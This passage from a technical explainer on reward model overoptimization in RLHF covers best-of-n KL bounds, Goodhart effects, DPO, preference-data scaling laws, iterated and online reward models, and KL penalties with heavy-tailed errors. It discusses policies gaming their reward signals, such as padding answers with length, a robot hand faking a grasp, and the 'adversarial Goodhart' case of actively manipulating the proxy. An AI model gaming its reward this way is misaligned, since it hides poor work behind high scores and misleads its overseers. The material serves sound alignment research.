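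$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log (n u^{n-1})\big] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$ for the largest of $n$ values.

The calculation assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability. This assumption fails for language models because they choose from a finite set of texts. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, like summaries A and B of the beach post in the first section. Best-of-4 returns the better one 15 times in 16, which gives a KL divergence of 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. For best-of-1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, but the true value cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the KL divergence when the policy always returns A.

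The error depends on how often samples repeat. If $c$ is the probability that two answers drawn from the reference policy are identical, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most $2n(n-1)c$. This is four times the expected number of identical pairs among $n$ answers, so developers can estimate this bound by counting duplicates. Most answers of a paragraph or more have a probability far below one in a trillion. If no answer has a probability above that level, the error at $n = 60{,}000$ is less than 0.01 nats.

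The formula can be loose for short answers. With Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, it was already loose at about $n = 20$ on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", though the researchers chose these prompts to show the problem. They propose a better estimate that uses the probability the reference policy gives to the selected answer. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true value, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with this, but they have no proof.

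Most prompts in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably called for answers long enough to make the formula accurate. But InstructGPT's prompts also include classification and question answering, where the same short answer can come up many times, and on those prompts the true KL divergence would be smaller than the plotted one. Correcting it would move the best-of-n results to the left, make best-of-n sampling look even more efficient compared with reinforcement learning, and change the fitted coefficients somewhat, but it would not change the $n$ at which gold reward peaks.

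### What the coefficients say about Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant classify Goodhart effects into four kinds. In one of them, regressional Goodhart, optimization selects for noise along with quality. Gao and colleagues used this classification to interpret their coefficients. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with $d$, and gold reward rises less steeply at first. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and the gold curve's $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart.

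Since regressional Goodhart alone produces no peak, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the downward bend, and so most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart, the reward model's failure on answers unlike its training data. As an example, it reports that optimized policies wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred a short one. On this reading, $\beta$ falls with reward model size because larger reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. In the fitted formulas, quality falls without limit past the peak.

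In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then add length without information. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. The effect may be stronger in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n picks among answers the reference policy already writes, where longer ones are more informative on average, whereas PPO can change the policy to pad its answers. A stronger effect would be consistent with the larger gap between proxy and gold reward early in the reinforcement learning runs, although the researchers did not test this.

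*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this, and they warn that the laws may break down once models are capable of it. Their policies were GPT-3 models with at most 6 billion parameters, so it is risky to apply the curves to much more capable systems.

The data separate these effects less neatly than the interpretation suggests. A straight line fitted the proxy scores poorly, so the difference between the two slopes is uncertain. A positive $\beta$ also has more than one possible cause. In the previous section's example, one rare defect with an enormous score made best-of-n reward peak and fall, even though every answer came from the reference policy. In best-of-n sampling, an "unfamiliar" answer can only be one too rare to have appeared in training. The reward model is trained on few answers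 to any one prompt, because its 90,000 comparisons are spread over many prompts, while best-of-60,000 picks the top one of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The 2023 version of the paper keeps only the regressional interpretation in its main text.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

If overoptimization came only from querying a frozen reward model with unfamiliar answers, methods that have no such model should escape it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and solves for the reward:

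$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant and gives a loss for the policy alone, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty strengths for each. In place of gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

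For all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the policies often did best after a quarter of one pass over the data and then got worse. IPO was the least prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. DPO and SLiC showed similar patterns with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's comparisons.

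Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports a hump-shaped curve and $d$ as the measure of distance, but does not show which formula is better. With 256 evaluation prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which hides small differences in shape. A win rate also cannot go below zero, so it cannot follow a formula that falls without limit.

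Smaller models did worse. Under the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter policy moved much further from its reference and overoptimized almost at once. Policy size hardly matters when the reward model is separate, but in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model. A small policy is therefore a poor reward model, and small reward models also overoptimized sooner in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

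Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the first two answers have equal probability, so a policy that splits 49/49/2 has the same loss as one that splits 1/1/98, although nobody judged the third answer. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible answers, so training has a lot of freedom to move probability to answers that no one has compared.

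When the researchers trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. On the summarization task, weaker models relied more heavily on length, a simple feature that often correlates with being preferred. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline. Within each model size, the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward had no discernible relationship with its win rate.

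### What a synthetic judge leaves out

The gold model's labels contain no noise. The answer it scored higher was always labeled the winner, even when the gap was only 0.01 and human labelers would have split almost evenly. Each comparison was therefore as informative as possible. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier and they went back to fixed labels. With human votes, the same number of comparisons would probably give a weaker reward model and an earlier peak, so neither the 2,000-comparison threshold nor the fitted coefficients should be applied to human data without adjustment.

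The gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models, and they probably share some biases that people do not, such as favoring a confident tone. When a proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it gains gold reward, which counts as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues write in the 2023 version that their method can therefore give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This weakens the result on reward model size, because the largest proxy has 3 billion parameters, half as many as the gold model. Part of its advantage may come from resembling the gold model more closely, which would not help it predict human preferences.

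The correct answer to the riddle is "A sponge", but the gold model scored the pothole answer higher. By gold reward, best-of-30,000 therefore beat best-of-10 on this prompt, though a person who knew the answer would have judged the best-of-30,000 response worse.

There is also a gap between the labels and what people actually want, which no synthetic experiment of this kind can measure. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that human trainers rewarded for grasping a ball when it had only positioned itself to look as if it was grasping it. The trainers' votes were the ground truth in that project, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have taught the robot the same behavior.

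## How much optimization a given amount of preference data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Its variables are the number of comparisons $M$ and the KL divergence $K$ that the developer allows between the optimized policy and its reference. The formula indicates how far a developer can usefully optimize a policy against a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons.

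### A selection problem

The formula comes from a simple model with a fixed collection of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability $p$. When $p$ is large, comparisons collected for one prompt often involve answers that are also admissible for another, so $p$ represents how well preference data carries over between prompts. The developer picks $M$ pairs of answers to label without knowing the rewards or the future prompts.

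The reference policy chooses among the admissible answers without any knowledge of their rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The optimized policy may use the labels in any way it likes, provided that its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain $\Delta$ over the reference policy then satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

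The proof treats $K$ and $M$ separately. For $K$, the reference policy picks an answer at least $z$ standard deviations above average with a probability of roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$. Moving all probability onto such answers gives a KL divergence of about $z^2/2$, so a limit of $K$ allows $z = \sqrt{2K}$. The exact argument uses a standard inequality between KL divergence and averages, which gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

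A set of $M$ pairs contains at most $2M$ different answers, and the labels give no information about any others, whose expected reward is still $\mu$. The policy can therefore gain no more than it would by always choosing the best admissible answer among those $2M$. On average about $2pM$ of them are admissible, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The 1 in the formula covers prompts for which no labeled answer is admissible or better than average.

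Aouad and colleagues construct a policy whose gain comes close to the upper bound. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws up to $e^K$ of the admissible answers at random and returns the best. For large budgets its gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Since $\log\sqrt{2M}$ is half of $\log(2M)$, the guaranteed gain and the upper bound differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$ when $p$ is fixed and $M$ is very large. At realistic sizes the gap can be wider. With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 2.0 in the guarantee and 8.7 in the upper bound, so the gains differ by a factor of about 2.

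The upper bound is the same when the labels are noisy. In that case, the procedure ranks answers by the share of comparisons each one won, and the errors average out with enough comparisons.

### How far to push

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so the data would support more optimization while $K$ is below $\log(pM)$, but increasing $K$ beyond that cannot increase the gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. For two values of $p$, the table gives $\log(1+2pM)$, beyond which extra KL divergence is useless, and the largest possible gain.

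| Comparisons | Useful KL, $p=1$ | Largest gain, $p=1$ | Useful KL, $p=0.01$ | Largest gain, $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8 σ | 2.6 nats | 2.3 σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5 σ | 5.3 nats | 3.3 σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2 σ | 8.7 nats | 4.2 σ |

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to $\log n - 1$, so the advice means that $n$ can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons supports doubling the samples per prompt, which adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would then justify only about 1.4 times as many steps when $p=1$.

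In the model, going beyond $\log(pM)$ brings no gain but also does no harm. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each answer's gold reward given the labels, so a policy that maximizes it earns, on average, a gold reward equal to its proxy reward. This gold reward levels off as $K$ grows and never falls. The warning against overshooting comes from experiments with trained reward models, which are not ideal estimators. It is also hard to turn this advice into a number, since nobody has measured $p$ for a real dataset.

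### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They took 1,000 opening prompts from a public collection of conversations in which users had compared chatbots, and drew 600 answers to each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter chat model. Pairing these answers gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

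The researchers then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and computed the average gold reward of best-of-n sampling for $n$ up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward at any $n$. To check the method, they also reweighted the same answers by $e^{\beta \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ sets the strength of optimization. This *exponential tilting* approximates the best policy under a KL penalty without training one.

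They fitted the peak gains with $a + b f(M)$ for four choices of $f$. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peaks that each fit explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | clean | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
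| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | clean | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fits badly everywhere, so returns to data clearly diminish in a logarithmic way. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. With clean labels, statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies but found no difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noise delays the predicted pattern until there are more comparisons to average over. They did not test the 4-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels.

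The two forms are hard to tell apart over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in $\log M$ that meets $\sqrt{\log M}$ at both ends differs from it by at most about 4 percent of the total rise. Separating them would take a much wider range of dataset sizes or much less noise.

The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They also trained the reward model for a single pass in batches of 600, so it received one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Some of the measured benefit of more data may therefore come from longer training or a wider range of prompts. In their own experiment on data size, Gao and colleagues had kept the number of training steps fixed to rule out an effect of longer training.

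The gold scores also don't follow the normal distribution that the model assumes. On four prompts examined, they had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, so very good answers were probably rarer than a normal distribution implies. The fits were still good, though an adjustable slope and intercept can absorb some of the mismatch.

### What more comparisons buy

As the number of comparisons $M$ grows from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.53 to 3.55. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would make the gain only 1.4 times as large.

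The fitted law has an intercept $a$, however, so the gain need not scale by that factor. The gain rises 1.4-fold if $a = 0$, but 2.9-fold if $a = -2b$ (an invented value). The theory would give a negative intercept when prompts overlap little, because the quantity inside its logarithm is then much smaller than $M$. With $p = 0.01$, the largest possible gain in the earlier table rises 1.8-fold over the same range instead of 1.4-fold.

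The intercept doesn't affect how the fit spreads the improvement over the data. Half of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is complete by about 10,000. Increasing the data from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add only about 30 percent as much improvement as increasing it from 600 to 300,000. Under the rival $\log M$ form it would add 37 percent, so the choice of form makes little difference to a developer deciding whether to buy ten times as many labels.

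These numbers describe a favorable case. The judge was a reward model instead of a person, and the researchers chose $n$ by looking at the gold reward, which developers cannot do. They never trained a policy, so every answer came from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning produces answers that the reference policy would almost never give, and the experiment does not test whether the same law applies to them. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice to let $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$ remains a prediction.

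The result is also restricted to comparisons from one fixed policy, and its proof relies on the developer choosing the pairs in advance. Using earlier results to choose later pairs would help somewhat, even in the selection model. With clean labels and $p=1$, a knockout tournament finds the best of $M+1$ answers with $M$ comparisons, whereas comparing every pair covers only about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. For large $M$ this raises the guaranteed gain by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. Any larger benefit must come from something the selection model leaves out. Its rewards are independent, so it has no kinds of answer for a reward model to misjudge and no unfamiliar region for the policy to drift into.

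### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers can collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, to predict how much this helps. Suppose that the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of $d/k$ each, and that each round starts the curve afresh. Adding up the $k$ gains gives

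$$R = k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log\frac dk\Big) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d) + \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log k$$

The last term, $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log k$, is the gain from retraining. It offsets part of the loss that $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ describes but does not change the $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ term, so in this analysis new data does not reduce the effect of the noise that optimization selects for from the start.

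The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which requires each new reward model to be as reliable around the current policy as the first one was around the initial policy. It also assumes that distances add up, so that four equal rounds take the policy four times as far from its starting point, or sixteen times as far in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew within a single run. They expected the formula to fail when rounds become very short, because it predicts an unlimited gain from retraining often enough.

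Taken literally, the formula puts the peak for $k$ rounds at $k$ times the height and $k$ times the distance of the single-round peak, so the height of the peak has no diminishing returns in $k$. With the invented coefficients of the previous section ($\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.6$, $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.24$), one round peaks at 1.08 standard deviations and 20 nats, while four rounds would peak at 4.3 standard deviations and about 320 nats. Stopping the four rounds at 20 nats would give 2.6 standard deviations.

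Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation over four rounds of RLHF. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the judge, the policy had 410 million parameters, and most proxy reward models had 70 million. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts, and PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. The researchers ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

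Retraining greatly reduced overoptimization. After one round, gold reward fell below its starting value beyond about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distances when each round restarted from the supervised policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed with each round, so the coefficients were not constant, and at first they changed in a way that reduced overoptimization. The improvement flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method.

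Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but some of its advantage comes from volume, since the reward model had four times as much data in the fourth round as in the first. Training only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, even though the reward model saw no more data than in the first round. Comparisons on the current policy's answers were therefore more useful than the same number on the initial policy's answers.

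Averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds worked about as well as using the newest model alone, at least for the 70-million-parameter proxies. By the fourth round, with 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score for each answer worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Wolf and colleagues also varied the starting policy for each round. Restarting from the supervised policy, as Bai and colleagues had done in their chat project, was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the last policy, the case described by Gao and colleagues' formula, did worst. KL divergence accumulated, the policy's answers became less varied, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that started from a mixture of the old and new parameters improved steadily but did not catch up with those restarted from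 the supervised policy.

This is evidence against the formula only for long rounds. The formula assumes that each round ends before its curve starts to fall, but these first rounds ran far past their peak, so the next round started from a damaged policy. Wolf and colleagues conclude that stopping early matters more when the policy is not reset between rounds. Nobody has yet tested the predicted bonus with rounds that stop at their peak.

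### Updating the reward model after every batch

Shorter rounds bring the reward model closer to the current policy, but retraining from scratch each time takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the offline version, all comparisons came from the initial policy. In the periodic version, the researchers collected about 25,600 comparisons at a time from the latest policy, then retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data collected so far, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. In the online version, they updated both models slightly after every 64 comparisons.

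The most efficient method also chose which pairs of answers the judge compared. The reward model had 100 small additional scoring networks, each trained separately on the same choices. The policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and the method sent the judge the pair whose outcome these networks disagreed about most. On a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

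With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, Asghari and colleagues' online method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Policies trained with earlier online methods had improved and then suddenly got worse. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that raises or lowers the probability of each answer. Without the constant, they had to lower the learning rate or go back to an earlier version of the policy, and both gave worse results.

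The abstract also projects that a million online comparisons would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold reduction in data. The researchers measured offline training only up to 200,000 comparisons, so the projection extends that curve 5,000-fold. It assumes that the win rate after $n$ comparisons is $1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score advantage then grows with $\log n$ once the win rate is high. A curve in $\sqrt{\log n}$, which fitted Aouad and colleagues' data about as well as one in $\log n$, would give a different projection.

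The tenfold saving was measured in a simulation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices, with realistic randomness, and also judged the final win rates, so the result has the same weakness as other experiments with a synthetic judge. The report also leaves out the details needed to reproduce the results.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

Some methods from 2026 keep adjusting the reward model during training without collecting new human judgments. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score clearly above this average become positive examples for the reward model, and answers clearly below it become negative ones. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 percent, and the policy's length-adjusted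 win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.7 to 54.2 percent.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report larger gains. Their reward model also reads the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing an answer. After each training step, they update the components that combine the hidden states with the score, using the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a winner and a loser. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent with one policy and 78.6 percent with another. With the second policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.5 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for a frozen reward model.

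Neither method adds information about what people want, because the reward model supplies its own labels. The upper bound of Aouad and colleagues holds however the proxy is fitted, so in their model these labels cannot raise the bound. The labels can only help the reward model make better use of the original comparisons or bring in knowledge from elsewhere. A control experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the hidden states provided that outside knowledge. With a frozen reward model, the win rate on Reddit summaries was 75.3 percent. It fell to 66.9 percent when they updated only the scoring layer on the reward model's own labels, and rose to 81.6 percent when they included the hidden states.

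Human demonstrations are another source of outside information. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward that learns to distinguish 4,000 human-approved answers from the policy's own. When the researchers fitted this reward once and froze it, the policy learned a shortcut based on answer length. Refitting the reward on the policy's recent answers suppressed the shortcut, because the demonstrations stayed fixed while the policy's answers moved away from them. The benefit for overall quality depended on which text features the reward could use.

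*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) leaves the preference reward model unchanged and corrects its mistakes with separate penalties. A language model searches the policy's recent answers, especially those that training is reinforcing, for signs that the policy is exploiting the reward. It writes a criterion for each pattern it finds, and a judge model penalizes later answers that meet that criterion. The list of penalties changes as new patterns appear, but the method can only correct exploits that the language model recognizes.

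## The KL penalty as a brake

New comparisons cost money, so most developers also rely on a cheaper safeguard, the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its reference model. The penalty contains no information about which answers the reward model gets wrong.

### The best policy under the penalty

The first section gave the best policy under the penalty without proof. With the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1, it is:

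$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To prove this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and put the result into the penalized objective. For any policy $\pi$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. This is the exponential tilting that Aouad and colleagues used to simulate optimization.

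Suppose the reference policy gives three answers to a prompt, and the reward model badly overrates the rarest one. All the numbers are invented.

| | Reference policy | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 0.7$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer (proxy 1, gold 1) | 20% | 29% | 49% | 6% |
| Ordinary answer (proxy 0, gold 0) | 79.9% | 71% | 47% | 0.5% |
| Bad answer (proxy 3, gold −2) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% | 93% |
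| Average proxy reward | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 2.86 |
| Average gold reward | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 | −1.80 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 6.3 |

The strong penalty ($\beta = 2$) prevents almost all of the harm but also most of the gain, while the weak one ($\beta = 0.25$) lets the bad answer dominate. The good answer is 200 times as likely as the bad one under the reference policy, but the proxy favors the bad one by 2 points. The odds of good to bad under the optimized policy are $200\,e^{-2/\beta}$ to 1, so the bad answer becomes more likely when $\beta$ falls below 0.38. If the bad answer were ten times rarer under the reference policy, this threshold would be 0.26. The threshold is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the reference odds, so a bad answer must be far rarer before developers can loosen the penalty much.

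A coefficient of 0.7 gives a gold reward of about 0.40, almost the highest that any coefficient can reach here, whereas a policy that always gave the good answer would earn 1. The reference policy and the reward model determine which policies training can reach, and the coefficient only selects one of them.

### Changing the coefficient in practice

Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the KL penalty while holding the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, and a penalty made it level off earlier on the same curve. They conclude that the penalty affects gold reward in a similar way to stopping the run early.

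The closed form suggests why. In an idealized version of PPO, each step maximizes the reward minus $c$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy. Each step then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/c}$, so after $k$ steps the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{kr/c}$. This is the best policy under a penalty of $\beta = c/k$. An idealized run without a penalty therefore passes through every tilted policy, and a penalty only determines which one the run converges to.

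Contrary to this idealized picture, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one at the same KL divergence. Their gold reward was not measurably higher. One possible explanation is that the penalty discourages changes unrelated to reward, leaving more of the KL divergence for raising the proxy reward, but the extra proxy reward may have come from the reward model's errors. A developer who sees only the proxy reward would wrongly conclude that the penalty had made training more efficient.

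Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had seen some evidence of this. They tested only one combination of model sizes. Even in their runs without an explicit penalty, PPO's objective implicitly penalized divergence from a recent policy. In a well-tuned implementation, this makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. They do not know why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one. An optimizer without the implicit penalty might benefit more from an explicit one than PPO did.

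### Errors with heavy tails

In the three-answer example, a strong enough KL penalty works. But if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, no KL penalty is strong enough.

Their argument starts with the distribution of scores under the reference policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all answers scoring above $t$ to $1/t$, scaling the remaining answers down evenly. These answers score more than $t$ and now appear with probability $1/t$, so the average score rises by about 1 or more. The KL divergence of the change is approximately

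$$\frac1t \log\frac{1/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

The table shows the exact KL divergence for each of two score distributions. In the heavy-tailed one, the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and in the light-tailed one it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of a score above $t$ | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
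| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the heavy tail, the same rise in average score requires less and less KL divergence as the threshold goes up. Replacing $1/t$ with $c/t$ raises the average by about $c$ or more, for any $c$, and the KL divergence still shrinks to zero. With a light tail, it does not shrink to zero. The same construction works for a language model, because the reward depends only on the finished text and a policy can reproduce any reweighting of texts token by token.

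If true utility is light-tailed, a policy's average utility approaches the reference policy's as its KL divergence from the reference approaches zero. A heavy-tailed error therefore allows policies with a very high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no gain in utility. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. In the closed form, $Z$ is infinite for every coefficient $\beta$ when the error is heavy-tailed, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

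Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, which could still raise utility. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward function rules the problem out. Clipping the scores would bound the reward, but it can misrepresent the goal when extreme outcomes matter. A trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge losses into account.

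The closed form also shows why loosening the penalty keeps helping when the error is light-tailed and independent of utility. Write the proxy as $V + X$, where $V$ is utility and $X$ is error. The tilting factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, and because $X$ is independent of $V$, its factor cancels from the average utility:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[V e^{V/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big]}$$

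The right side rises as $\beta$ falls, and it rises without limit if utility has no upper bound. Reward model error still reduces the utility gained at a given KL divergence. If utility and error are both normal, a policy at $K$ nats gains $\rho\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations of utility, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and utility. At 10 nats, a policy trained with a perfect reward model would gain 4.5 standard deviations, and one trained with a reward model that has 70 percent accuracy on noiseless labels ($\rho = 0.59$) would gain 2.6.

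Even if the reward model's error has light tails, optimization can stop improving utility when the error depends on utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, yet a total score above 5 is more than 10,000 times as likely to come from an answer in that range as from one with utility above 5. Under strong optimization, nearly every selected answer therefore comes from that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average utility as 0, but it is 1, because the highest totals come from the upper edge of the range. With either limit, loosening the KL penalty eventually stops improving utility.

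### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues found evidence of light tails in two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Starling 7B. With each model, they scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, in addition to the 16,000 Llama 7B-chat texts mentioned earlier. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is.

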